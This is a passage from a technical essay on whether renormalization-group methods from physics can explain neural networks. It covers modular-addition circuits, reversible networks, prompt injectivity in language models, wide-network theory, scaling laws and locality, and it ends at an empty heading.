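Neural networks can show the many-to-one problem even on very simple tasks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around to zero at 59 as hours do at 12 on a clock. One network had ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, and the other had its attention held constant. Both networks learned to represent the numbers as points around circles but used the circles differently.

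The network with ordinary attention used the "clock" algorithm, which adds the angles of the two inputs. This requires multiplying their coordinates, and attention can do that. For inputs a and b, each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

The network with constant attention used the "pizza" algorithm. It averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and finds the answer from the line through the centre on which that point lies. The score is

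|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor doesn't depend on c, so the same answer usually gets the highest score. But the factor makes the scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores.

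The pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the clock network with three circles was right every time. No one could have predicted this difference from the two intact networks' answers alone.

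A defender of RG can reply that the two algorithms are the same at a coarser level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives evidence for this. It finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. The neurons form clusters, and each cluster responds to numbers at its own spacing. In one cluster of one pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. This cluster narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and clusters with other spacings rule out the remaining wrong candidates.

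This is the kind of simplification that proponents of the RG program hope for, and it reveals what the networks share. But it omits the factor that determines what happens when circles are missing. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on what we want to predict.

### Do networks throw information away?

So far the argument has assumed that networks, like RG steps, discard detail. They don't have to. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that can be run backwards from its last hidden layer to the exact input. It splits the activity in each layer into two halves, x and y, and computes

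new x = y, new y = x + F(y).

To undo the step, one reads off y, recomputes F(y) and subtracts it. This works for any function F, even one with no inverse.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version of the reversible network had an error rate of 24.7%, the same as a comparable ordinary network, but needed about seven times as many parameters. A version about the size of the ordinary network had an error rate of 26.7%. Running it backwards reproduced the photographs to within a few parts in a million. A network can therefore classify images well without discarding any information before the final step, which turns the last layer into 1,000 class scores.

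The reversible network still responds much more strongly to some changes in an image than to others. An image consists of about 150,000 numbers, so it can be changed slightly in that many independent directions. A thousand of these directions account for 80% of the network's squared response to small changes, and ten thousand account for 97%. The network keeps every distinction between images but makes most of them tiny. This resembles the Ising chain's loss of precision, and recovering the image would be very hard without the explicit procedure for the inverse.

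Researchers have long disputed whether ordinary networks lose information during training. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that a network first fits its data and then enters a much longer compression phase, in which its hidden layers lose information about the input. They thought this compression was why networks generalise. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found that neither claim holds in general. The compression came mostly from the choice of nonlinear function. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and +1, and researchers usually estimate information by sorting activations into bins, so the estimate falls as activations crowd into the end bins. Networks that used ReLU, which keeps rising on one side, showed no compression phase.

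According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), the defenders replied that their critics didn't know how to estimate mutual information. With a different estimator, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks sometimes compress and sometimes don't, and can learn either way. A later review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), calls the results inconsistent and describes work that equates the fall in mutual information with geometric compression, in which representations move closer together. That would fit the reversible network, where distinctions shrink without vanishing. A method with limited resolution would measure the shrinkage as lost information.

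One of Saxe and colleagues' results is more favourable to RG. When only part of the input matters for the task, the hidden layers do compress the irrelevant part, even if their total information about the input keeps rising. This compression happens while the network fits the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

### Language models and their prompts

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model almost surely maps different prompts to different internal states, even when only the states at the last position are compared. Such a map is called injective.

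The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters. The model's components are analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so this distance is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the distance isn't zero, so random initial parameters give a collision with probability zero. They also show that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't produce collisions either.

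They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of six models and found no collisions. Their algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time, by trying candidates until the internal state matches. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. However, it needs the states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

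The theorem is a weaker objection to coarse-graining than it looks. It applies to models with random parameters as well as trained ones, so it isn't evidence of what information training preserves. It also assumes unlimited numerical precision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last state consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits if each number is stored in 16 bits. A token carries up to 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and the model accepts prompts of 128,000 tokens. Some different prompts must therefore produce the same state, although nearly all of the possible prompts are gibberish.

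Measurements also suggest that the practical problem is lost precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few with activations rounded to 4 bits. For the prompts that are hardest to tell apart, the distance between states per changed token also shrank as the context grew.

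### Information that a network holds but does not use

For coarse-graining, whether a network uses information matters more than whether the information is present. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, separated the two with another reversible classifier. Its last layer has as many numbers as the image, but its decision depends on only 1,000 of them, the class scores. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first.

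The ignored numbers also contained information about the right answer. In a simpler test, a classifier had to identify which of two nested spheres a point lay on. It was right every time on ordinary data, yet a point could be moved from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its output. A second classifier, trained on the ignored numbers, didn't have this weakness. The proposed explanation is that the usual training loss rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label, but not for using the rest. Ordinary networks had the same fault.

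*What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) suggests that reversible networks gradually separate relevant from irrelevant components, so that the final step can drop the irrelevant ones. On this view, a network can coarse-grain without being many-to-one, because later computation stops depending on some of the information the network carries. Even the final step may drop less than expected. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed images from class scores alone, and for one type of classifier the reconstructions could pass for the originals at a quick glance.

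Having all the information can even make a mechanism harder to identify. A common way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm is to find the part of its internal state that should hold one of the algorithm's variables and replace that part with its value from another input. The output should then change as the algorithm predicts. This test requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including injectivity.

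They demonstrated this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Language models with random parameters can't do this task, yet they passed the test perfectly when the map was flexible enough, because the map itself did the computation. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but then the conclusion depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. The 2014 mapping between RG and deep learning had a similar defect, because its definition was loose enough to include machines that had learned nothing. A coarse-graining rule for networks also needs limits on its complexity, which physics doesn't supply.

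### A map of theories instead of an inverse

The roadmap team's main reply to Steiner was that RG in the high-energy style doesn't need an inverse. High-energy physicists do follow couplings towards shorter distances. For example, they can calculate that the strength of electromagnetism rises from about 1/137 in everyday conditions to about 1/128 at the energies of large colliders, and experiments confirm this. The calculation works because they know which charged particles contribute. Similarly, one can invert the Ising formula if one already knows that J is positive and that only neighbours interact. Nobody has a comparable list of ingredients for a trained network.

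But interpretability researchers, unlike particle physicists, have the complete fine-grained description, because they have the network's weights. Explicit renormalization starts from the weights and works towards something simpler, so it doesn't need to run backwards. This answers the objection for the program's stated goal, but the objection still applies to any argument from the coarse description back to the details. Safety researchers often want to make such arguments, both to infer a mechanism from behaviour and to predict what a model will do on inputs where the omitted details matter.

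The team also replied that there may be many ways to coarse-grain a network, and that a sparse autoencoder can be seen as one. That is fair, but in physics different coarse-grainings of the same magnet agree on quantities such as critical exponents, which is how physicists know that a result describes the magnet and not their method. Sparse autoencoders don't yet have an equivalent check. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that training runs with different data or settings can produce different features, that important features can be missing, and that the features are not guaranteed to reflect how the network computes its output.

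One proposed criterion for choosing between coarse-grainings is that an interpretability tool shouldn't produce features finer than anything the network has learned. A network trained on finite data for a finite time has learned structure only down to some resolution, called its implicit cutoff. The tool's own resolution, such as the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, is an explicit cutoff. Nobody yet knows how to measure the implicit cutoff in general.

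### Invertible versions of RG

Some forms of RG can be run backwards. Li and Wang (2018), in *Neural Network Renormalization Group*, built one, called NeuralRG, from reversible networks. Each stage first reduces the correlations between neighbouring variables. Then, from each block of four, it passes one variable to the next stage and sets the other three aside. On a 16 × 16 Ising model at its critical point, 256 variables become 64, then 16, then 4.

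Running the network backwards reproduces the original exactly if one still has the 252 variables set aside along the way. Drawing new random values for them instead produces a different magnet with approximately the right statistics, and Li and Wang use this to generate samples quickly. They also point out that ordinary RG has no inverse, and that NeuralRG has one because it preserves information, which it does by keeping the variables.

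Diffusion models learn to fill in the detail that noise removes. Greenspan and colleagues call the process of adding and removing noise approximately invertible. However, once the noise has hidden a face, the model can only supply one that is plausible given its training data. That is enough for generating pictures, but it would be a poor way to find out what mechanism a particular network contains, because the answer would describe a typical mechanism and not necessarily the one in that network.

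Jordan Cotler and Semon Rezchikov showed in 2022 that an exact form of RG, Polchinski's equation, can be written as a problem in optimal transport, the theory of moving a probability distribution into a new shape as efficiently as possible. The flow smooths the distribution much as heat spreads through a metal bar. Heat flow can be reversed in principle, but it damps fine detail extremely fast. By the time a ripple in temperature has faded to a tenth of its height, a ripple a quarter as long has faded to 10⁻¹⁶ of its height. Reversing the flow would multiply any measurement error at that smaller scale by 10¹⁶, causing the same loss of precision as in the Ising chain.

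### Bounding what a coarse description leaves out

If the details can't be recovered, the next best thing would be a guarantee that they don't matter. In the most ambitious part of their 2026 proposal, Greenspan and colleagues aim to show that, given the coarse description, no disturbance confined to the discarded directions can change a chosen observable by more than a known amount ε. One such observable might be the probability that a model produces a certain harmful output. They also describe a weaker, probabilistic guarantee that depends on how fine and coarse variables occur together, which they think is more achievable.

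Of the two versions, only the strict one rules out harm concentrated on rare inputs. Suppose the discarded details change the probability of a harmful output by 0.001 on average. They might have no effect on 999 inputs in a thousand and make a harmful output certain on the remaining one. In that case, a model that answers a billion queries would produce a million harmful outputs.

The Ising chain provides an example of a strict bound. Even if the couplings along the chain differ, the average product of two spins is the product of tanh J over all the links between them. For spins sixteen places apart with J = 1 throughout, this is 0.013. If an adversary changes one link in any way, the factor for that link must stay between −1 and 1, so the average product stays between −0.017 and 0.017. This bound holds for every possible change to the link, without any need for testing.

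If the adversary may instead change all sixteen links slightly, from 1 to at most 1.5, the average product can reach 0.20, fifteen times its original value. Many small coordinated changes do far more than a single unlimited one. A bound applies only to the disturbances it allows for, and a bound for a neural network would have to allow for inputs designed to make the network fail.

A bound for a deep network must also account for how errors grow across layers. If each layer could enlarge the discarded part by 20%, then 32 layers could enlarge it about 340 times, and an error of 0.001 would become 0.34. In the magnets for which physicists can prove such results, locality keeps distant parts from influencing one another strongly. A proof for networks would need a property that limits influence in a similar way, and it would have to hold for every input, not just those in a test set. Disturbing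 the discarded directions and measuring the output is a good way to find violations of the bound, but it can't show that there are none.

An irrelevant coupling, one that shrinks under coarse-graining, can still affect large-scale behaviour. In a magnet with more than four dimensions, a standard model of the free energy near the critical point is tm² + um⁴, where m is the magnetisation. The coupling u is irrelevant, but it can't safely be set to zero. Below the critical temperature t is negative, and the free energy is lowest at m² = −t/(2u), which becomes infinite as u goes to zero. Physicists call such a coupling dangerously irrelevant. Greenspan and colleagues list features of this kind among the ways their approach could fail, along with a wrong choice of scale or cutoff.

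They expect rigorous separation of scales to be shown first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and propose building a toy network with a known hierarchy of features to study it. They don't prove a bound for any trained network. Even a perfect bound would guarantee only that a coarse description is accurate, not that the behaviour it describes is good. In the reversible classifier with the mismatched photographs, changing the ignored numbers has exactly zero effect on the class probabilities, so ε = 0, but the classifier still gets the images wrong.

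### Whether RG explains anything by itself

Philosophers of physics have debated the related question of whether the mathematics of RG can explain a phenomenon without further physical facts. Margaret Morrison held that the structure of the theory, with its fixed points and its limit of infinite size, is enough to explain how large-scale behaviour emerges. Castellani and co-authors argued against this in 2023. A fluid and a magnet may share a universality class, but they are still different systems, and explaining what a particular system does also requires the facts that distinguish it, such as its size, boundaries or impurities.

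Greenspan's roadmap applies the second view to networks, where the additional facts would concern the data, the architecture and the training. The modular addition experiments support this. The remainder algorithm explains why both networks give the right sums, but to explain why one learned the clock algorithm and the other the pizza algorithm, we also need to know that Zhong and colleagues held the second network's attention constant.

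## Renormalization of wide networks and of scaling laws

RG's most exact results about neural networks describe the statistics of a population of networks with the same architecture and different random weights. They leave out what distinguishes one trained network from another. The statistics become simpler as the networks get wider, much as a litre of gas is easier to describe than ten molecules.

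### Random networks of infinite width

In a network with one hidden layer of N units and random weights, the output for a given input is a sum of N random contributions, each scaled by 1/√N so that the total doesn't grow with N. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this output over random draws of the weights approaches a Gaussian as N increases, and the outputs for several inputs approach a joint Gaussian. At infinite width the network's output is therefore a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the average output is zero, all its statistics depend only on the kernel K(x, y), the average product of the outputs for inputs x and y.

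Physicists call this a free theory, a theory without interactions. James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner proposed treating the departures from a bell curve at finite width as interactions, which weaken as the network gets wider. In *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* (2022), Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary developed equations meant to work further from the infinite-width limit, where the interactions are not small.

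In a deep network, departures from a Gaussian distribution accumulate from layer to layer. The simplest example is a linear network with n units in every layer and Gaussian weights. For a fixed input, the values in the first layer are exactly Gaussian. The variance of a second-layer unit is the average of the n squared first-layer values, which differs from one network to the next. Across networks, the unit's values therefore follow a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Each further layer multiplies the variance by another random factor. After L layers, the average fourth power of a unit's value is (1 + 2/n)^(L−1) times that of a Gaussian with the same variance. With 50 layers of 1,000 units, the excess is about 10%. With 50 layers of 50 units, the fourth power is nearly seven times the Gaussian value.

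When L is much smaller than n, the excess is roughly 2L/n, so it depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) find that the same ratio controls the corrections in nonlinear networks. A network behaves like an infinitely wide one when this ratio is small, but fluctuations dominate when it is large.

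### A flow from layer to layer

Roberts and Yaida call their method "representation group flow". They get the distribution of values in one layer by averaging over the values in the previous layer, much as a renormalization-group step sums over the spins it removes. The resulting distribution has the same general form but different parameters, so the kernel and the strength of the interactions change with depth, just as couplings change with scale.

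The analogy is looser than the one for a lattice, because the number of units need not decrease and nothing distinguishes finer units from coarser ones. Greenspan and colleagues point out that the book avoids the word "field" because distances between units within a layer have no meaning. But unlike the 2014 mapping to Boltzmann machines, this flow has equations that researchers can solve and check.

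For a single input, the kernel is the average squared value of a unit before the nonlinear function φ acts on it. At infinite width it obeys

K′ = C_b + C_W ⟨φ(z)²⟩,

where C_b is the variance of the biases (constants added to each unit), C_W is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width, and the average is over a Gaussian z with variance K. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the average is K/2. Without biases, each layer therefore multiplies K by C_W/2. Setting C_W = 2 preserves the signal at any depth. If C_W is 10% too low, 50 layers reduce K to 0.5% of its starting value, and if it is 10% too high, they increase it 117-fold.

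For most other functions, K moves towards a fixed point, and the network is critical if neither small deviations from that point nor the difference between two similar inputs grows or shrinks exponentially. Roberts and Yaida sort nonlinear functions into universality classes by how they behave at criticality. K stays constant for ReLU, while it decays slowly, as a power of the depth, for tanh and sine. The sigmoid function, once a standard choice, has no critical setting.

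### Order, chaos and the depth a signal can reach

The condition on similar inputs marks a transition between two phases of random networks. In the ordered phase, different inputs become indistinguishable in the later layers, while in the chaotic phase, nearly identical inputs become seemingly unrelated. In both phases, the last layer loses the information needed for training.

The quantity that separates the phases is

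χ = C_W ⟨φ′(z)²⟩,

the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two very similar inputs. The ordered phase has χ below 1, the chaotic phase has χ above 1, and χ = 1 is the critical point, often called the edge of chaos. In the ordered phase, the distance fades over a characteristic depth of ξ = 1/|ln χ| layers. This is about 9 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 100 at χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at the critical point, as the correlation length does in a magnet.

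*Deep Information Propagation* (2016) used this to predict that a network can learn only if information can pass all the way through it. The paper tested the prediction on fully connected networks of many depths, using two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The networks trained when their depth was not much larger than ξ, and failed otherwise. The depth ξ also limits the correlation between the gradients for two inputs. The result is useful because an engineer can calculate ξ from the variances of the weights and biases before training starts.

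It is also a better example of a phase transition than most in machine learning. Depth corresponds to system size, and since ξ is roughly 1/|χ − 1| near the critical point, a network of L layers can tolerate a deviation of χ from 1 of order 1/L. Doubling the depth halves the tolerable range, so the transition sharpens at a predictable rate. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares it to absorbing phase transitions, in which a system can enter a state but never leave it. In a network, two inputs that produce identical values in one layer do so in every later layer.

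The relative-entropy curves of Erdmenger and colleagues showed no sign of this transition, and *Opening the Black Box* (2024) suggests that their Gaussian approximation may be the reason.

All of this concerns networks before training. It predicts whether an architecture can learn, but two networks that both start at the critical point may still learn different algorithms.

### Removing what the data cannot teach

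Very wide networks remain simple during training because each hidden unit has to change so little. To change the output by a given amount, N hidden units acting together each need to change by only about 1/√N, or 1% if N is 10,000. At infinite width the hidden features don't change at all, although the output does. This is the kernel regime, in which the network's kernel at random initialization determines what it learns.

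To see what it learns, one splits the kernel into modes. Each mode is a pattern of outputs over the possible inputs, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly random networks tend to produce that pattern. Suppose there are η training examples, with random noise of variance σ² in their labels. When the noise is large, the average trained network reproduces a fraction

λ / (λ + σ²/η)

of each mode in the target function. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, a mode with λ = 0.1 is 91% learned, one with λ = 0.01 is half learned and one with λ = 0.001 is 9% learned.

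The formula fails when the labels have no noise. It then gives a fraction of 1 for every mode, so that 100 examples would teach a network infinitely many patterns exactly. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, correct this with RG. They start from the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, which the data can't teach, and sum over them a few at a time. An unlearned mode still adds a random amount to the network's output at each training example. To the remaining modes this looks like extra noise in the labels, with variance λ. Removing modes therefore gives a flow in the effective noise:

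σ_c² = σ² + c,

where c is the sum of the eigenvalues removed so far. The flow stops at the first mode that the data can teach.

For example, suppose the kth eigenvalue is 1/k² and the labels have no noise. The eigenvalues beyond the Kth add up to about 1/K, and this sum acts as the effective noise. Mode K is half learned when its eigenvalue equals the effective noise divided by the number of examples, η, so 1/K² = 1/(Kη) and K = η. With a hundred examples, the network learns roughly a hundred modes, which is much more sensible.

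The same argument gives a scaling law, which is a power law for how the loss falls as the data grow. If the eigenvalues fall as k^(−(1+α)) and the target follows the same pattern, the loss falls as η^(−α). With a fixed, large amount of label noise, it falls as η^(−α/(1+α)). In the example, α is 1, so ten times the data cuts the loss by a factor of 10 without noise and about 3 with it. Howard and colleagues caution that their approximation is at the edge of its validity in the noiseless case, although the exponent matches one that other theorists had already derived without RG.

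The idea of an effective noise level also predates their paper. RG adds a rule for where to stop and a way to handle modes that are not independent. If an unlearned mode tends to be large at the same inputs as a learned one, the effective noise is higher at those inputs. In their test case, they used a kernel with only a linear and a quadratic mode to fit a fifth-degree polynomial that shares no component with either. Standard theory predicts an average output of zero, but their scheme predicts a small linear response, which appeared when they averaged over many sets of 100 examples. At their main settings the coefficient is at most 0.03 in size, while the target's typical size is about 11, so the test confirms the mechanism in a case where its effect is very small.

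### Power-law data and the loss curve

These calculations remove modes but omit the second half of an RG step, the rescaling, which is needed to determine which interactions are relevant. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) adds this rescaling for data with a power-law spectrum. Eigenvalues that fall as k^−(1+α) keep the same form if one removes the highest modes and stretches the numbering of the rest, as the Ising chain did when its surviving spins became neighbours. The mode number k therefore acts as the scale, with high k corresponding to fine detail.

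They also need an equilibrium, which ordinary training lacks. They get one by adding random noise of strength κ to gradient descent, along with a pull towards small weights, and running it until the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution. With P training examples, the network can learn the modes up to about

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

At α = 0.2, doubling the data increases the number of learnable modes by 78%. The fluctuations of the unlearned modes beyond k_P have no characteristic scale, like those of a magnet at its critical point. RG removes these modes one thin layer at a time.

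An infinitely wide network corresponds to a Gaussian fixed point, at which the modes don't interact. To move away from it, Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a term of strength U that is roughly proportional to the square of the total squared error. Such a term can come from finite width or from a change to the loss function. They find that its effect grows under coarse-graining, which makes it relevant in the renormalization-group sense.

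More data weakens the relevant interaction here, although one might expect such an interaction to matter more in larger problems. RG starts at the finest modes and stops at k_P. More data raises k_P, which leaves fewer steps in which the interaction can grow. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as the data increase, because both approach the Gaussian process. This is a form of universality, but the shared behaviour is that of a network whose features don't change.

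If the squared size of the target's kth component falls as k^−(1+β), each part of the loss falls as a power of P. The values below are for α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the case that they plot:

| Part of the loss | Exponent | Value | Reduction from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the average network | β/(1+α) | 0.25 | 44% |
| Variation among trained networks | α/(1+α) | 0.17 | 32% |
| Slowest correction from U | 2α/(1+α) | 0.33 | 54% |

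The corrections eventually disappear, but slowly. In this case, halving the slowest correction relative to the leading term takes 64 times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues accept that departures from Gaussian behaviour may be large at any realistic amount of data. They also find that the Gaussian fixed point becomes unstable when β is negative, meaning that too much of the target lies in fine detail. This agrees with separate work on linear networks, in which changing features altered how fast the networks learned these targets.

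The evidence for this comes from simulations of the model itself. In runs of 50 million steps, RG predicted the error in each mode better than either the Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction. The largest remaining discrepancies were near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes. In a second test, they halved the data from 1,000 examples to 500 and used the flow equations to find new settings that would keep the error in each mode the same. The simulations matched this prediction, but the adjustment amounts to little more than halving κ along with P, and they call the test artificial.

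They didn't test the exponents against real networks. Their plot of the loss compares two calculations, which agree for the interacting case only above about a million examples. Their approximation also makes the training loss equal the loss on new data, which is true only when strong noise keeps the network from fitting its examples closely. Published scaling laws for language models describe the loss on new data. Even a good match wouldn't show that their explanation is right, because other theorists get smooth power laws by adding up many skills that a network learns abruptly.

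### Where the lattice picture breaks down

Peraza Coppola and colleagues tried harder than most to carry out a complete RG calculation, so the difficulties they met are informative. In a uniform magnet, the laws are the same everywhere. Because of this translation invariance, waves can interact only if their wavenumbers add up correctly, but no such rule restricts kernel modes. The interaction between kernel modes is also not local, since the square of the total error couples every mode to every other.

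The modes are discrete too, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and rescaling these numbers doesn't generally give whole numbers, so they replace the modes with a continuous range. Different contributions to the interaction then grow at different rates under the same rescaling. Instead of a single growth exponent, they define a "scaling interval" of exponents. In the simplest case they treat, with α = 0.2 and β = 1.2, this interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4. The interaction is relevant throughout that range, but an interval that included zero would not settle whether the interaction was relevant.

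Their flow equations also depend on how much coarse-graining has been done, so they have no counterpart of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, the interacting fixed point that gives three-dimensional magnets their critical exponents. The exponents are also less universal than a magnet's, because they depend on α and β, which must be measured for each combination of data and architecture. The theory assumes a power law in the data and explains how it leads to a power law in the loss.

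They also acknowledge a more basic problem than these technical ones, that there is no "canonical" notion of scale in data or models. Erbin and colleagues, for example, use two different notions of scale for untrained networks with a special nonlinear function, which makes the kernel depend only on the distance between two inputs. In one version of their RG, the scale is the resolution of the data, and in the other it is the spread σ_W of the random weights. The second choice works because σ_W and the distance enter the exponent of the kernel only as a product, so doubling σ_W has the same effect on the exponent as moving all the inputs twice as far apart. Both versions are legitimate, but they answer different questions. For ordinary data, even the assumption that nearby inputs interact most strongly is an extra hypothesis.

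### Who chooses the cutoff?

A field theorist who commented on Greenspan's roadmap objected that renormalizing requires first choosing and justifying a regulator. In quantum field theory, a regulator makes infinite answers finite, for example by ignoring all momenta above some limit. Physicists then redefine the theory's constants so that measurable quantities don't depend on the limit. They can justify the limit because the theory is valid only at low energies. The commenter asked what the regulator is for a neural network, and whether the ratio of depth to width is a regulator or just the small parameter in a series expansion.

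The roadmap's side replied that a lattice needs only a rule for grouping variables, which leaves a lot of freedom, and that in Roberts and Yaida's book the rule is to apply one layer of the network. The commenter regards a lattice as a regulator too. The roadmap's side proposed the ratio of depth to width as one cutoff and the data distribution as another, and said that relating the two would take more work.

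The commenter seems right to doubt that the ratio of depth to width acts as a cutoff. It measures how large the corrections are and doesn't separate fine variables from coarse ones, although Roberts and Yaida call it the cutoff of their theory. The first learnable mode is a better candidate, because it marks the boundary between modes the network can learn from the data and modes it can't. The kernel, the noise and the number of examples determine its position.

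| Theory | Do features change in training? | What it predicts | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Information Propagation* | Covers only the start of training | Whether a network can be trained | Signal depth, from the initial variances |
| Roberts and Yaida | Yes, slightly, at finite width | Statistics over random starts | Depth divided by width |
| Howard and colleagues | No | Average output and loss | First learnable mode |
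| Peraza Coppola and colleagues | Weakly, through U | Error in each mode and average loss | First learnable mode |

Even this boundary between learned and unlearned modes is gradual. With α = 0.2, if mode 1,000 is half learned, then mode 147 is 91% learned and mode 6,800 is still 9% learned. A pure power-law spectrum has no gap that would give a natural place to cut. Greenspan and colleagues mention gaps in kernel spectra as a sign that a trained network has its own resolution, so their approach may work best on networks that depart from the power laws that this theory depends on.

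For safety, the third column of the table is the greater limitation. Because the loss is an average, a prediction of the loss curve could be accurate to several digits and still miss a dangerous response to a rare prompt.

### Letting the features change

The kernel regime leaves out how a network develops new internal features, which is what most people want to explain. The first correction for finite width includes some of this process. According to a 2026 review by Greenspan and colleagues, Roberts and Yaida's corrected theory makes roughly the same predictions as a fixed kernel equal to the average of the network's kernels before and after training, as long as the kernel changes only slightly.

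Other theories allow larger changes. By scaling the weights differently, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived equations in which the kernel evolves during training even at infinite width. Adjusting one number moves the network from fixed features to rapidly changing ones. Bordelon and Pehlevan applied the theory to CIFAR-10 as well as to toy problems. Kirsten Fischer and co-authors connected feature learning to the edge of chaos and found that a network's kernel adapts most readily near the critical point. If so, the initial variances affect both whether a network can train and how much its features can change.

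A network may also be in both regimes at once. Zhenfeng Tu and co-authors showed that in a two-layer linear network some components of the weights can stay close to their starting behaviour while others change actively. Greenspan and colleagues infer that assigning each mode to a regime may make more sense than labelling the whole network.

Some apparent feature learning can be explained by a change in the kernel's overall size. Noa Rubin and co-authors distinguished this from a change in particular directions set by the data. In linear networks, the average output is the same as if only the kernel's size had changed, so measuring that average alone can't distinguish the two. The directional change shows up in how the outputs vary together. Related field theories have also treated grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, as a first-order transition.

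These theories still describe averages over many networks, but a kernel can also be computed from a single network after training. Jennifer Lin has proposed this as a method for identifying the network's features. The kernel's eigenvalues would rank that network's modes. Researchers don't yet know how these modes relate to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

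## Architectures that mix scales

The theories of wide networks order a network's modes by eigenvalue. Most other forms of RG order variables by distance, and they work best when each variable interacts mainly with its neighbours. Steiner's fourth objection is that some architectures, perhaps including transformers with full attention, are designed to mix information from all scales. The roadmap team replied that long-range dependence only changes the kind of RG one needs. This is true of magnets, but there is little evidence yet that it holds for networks.

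### Why RG needs locality

Coarse-graining is useful only if the new description is about as simple as the old one. *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reviews the usual setting, in which the energy is a sum of terms that each involve a few neighbouring spins. An RG step turns one list of couplings into another. If the couplings stay short-ranged, the list stays short however large the magnet is. But if every spin can interact with every other, 1,000 spins have 499,500 pair couplings, and far more couplings among groups of three or four.

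On the square lattice, even the first RG step lengthens the list. Removing every second spin in a chequerboard pattern leaves a coarser square lattice, turned by 45 degrees, with three kinds of coupling:

- between nearest neighbours, ¼ ln cosh 4J
- across the diagonals, ⅛ ln cosh 4J
- among all four spins at once, ⅛ ln cosh 4J − ½ ln cosh 2J

At the critical coupling, J = 0.4407, these are 0.275, 0.137 and −0.036. Each spin now interacts with eight others instead of four. *Absence of Phase Transition for Antiferromagnetic Potts Models* gives the same count for a family of magnets whose spins can take more than two values. The next step is harder because the spins to be removed now interact with one another, so summing over them one at a time no longer works. Repeated exact removal generates couplings of ever longer range.

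Physicists therefore cut the list by hand, and the result depends on where they cut. If they keep only the nearest-neighbour coupling, every step lowers it, whatever its starting value. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) points out that the only fixed point at a finite coupling is then the trivial one at zero. This removes the phase transition from the theory. If they also keep the diagonal coupling and drop only the four-spin term, they get a fixed point at 0.507, about 15% above the exact value. Greenspan and colleagues use the square lattice to warn that exact removal gives a highly nonlocal theory, and that a theory cut by hand no longer preserves the measurable quantities exactly.

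Wilson's first version of the renormalization-group method, in 1965, avoided the problem by changing the model. According to *Drawing Scales Apart* (2021), a history of this work, Wilson kept only widely separated bands of particle momentum and deleted everything between them. The lower bands then shifted the energies of the higher ones only slightly, and by less as the gaps widened. Wilson assumed this separation of scales, and a trained network has no such gaps.

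### A transformer, step by step

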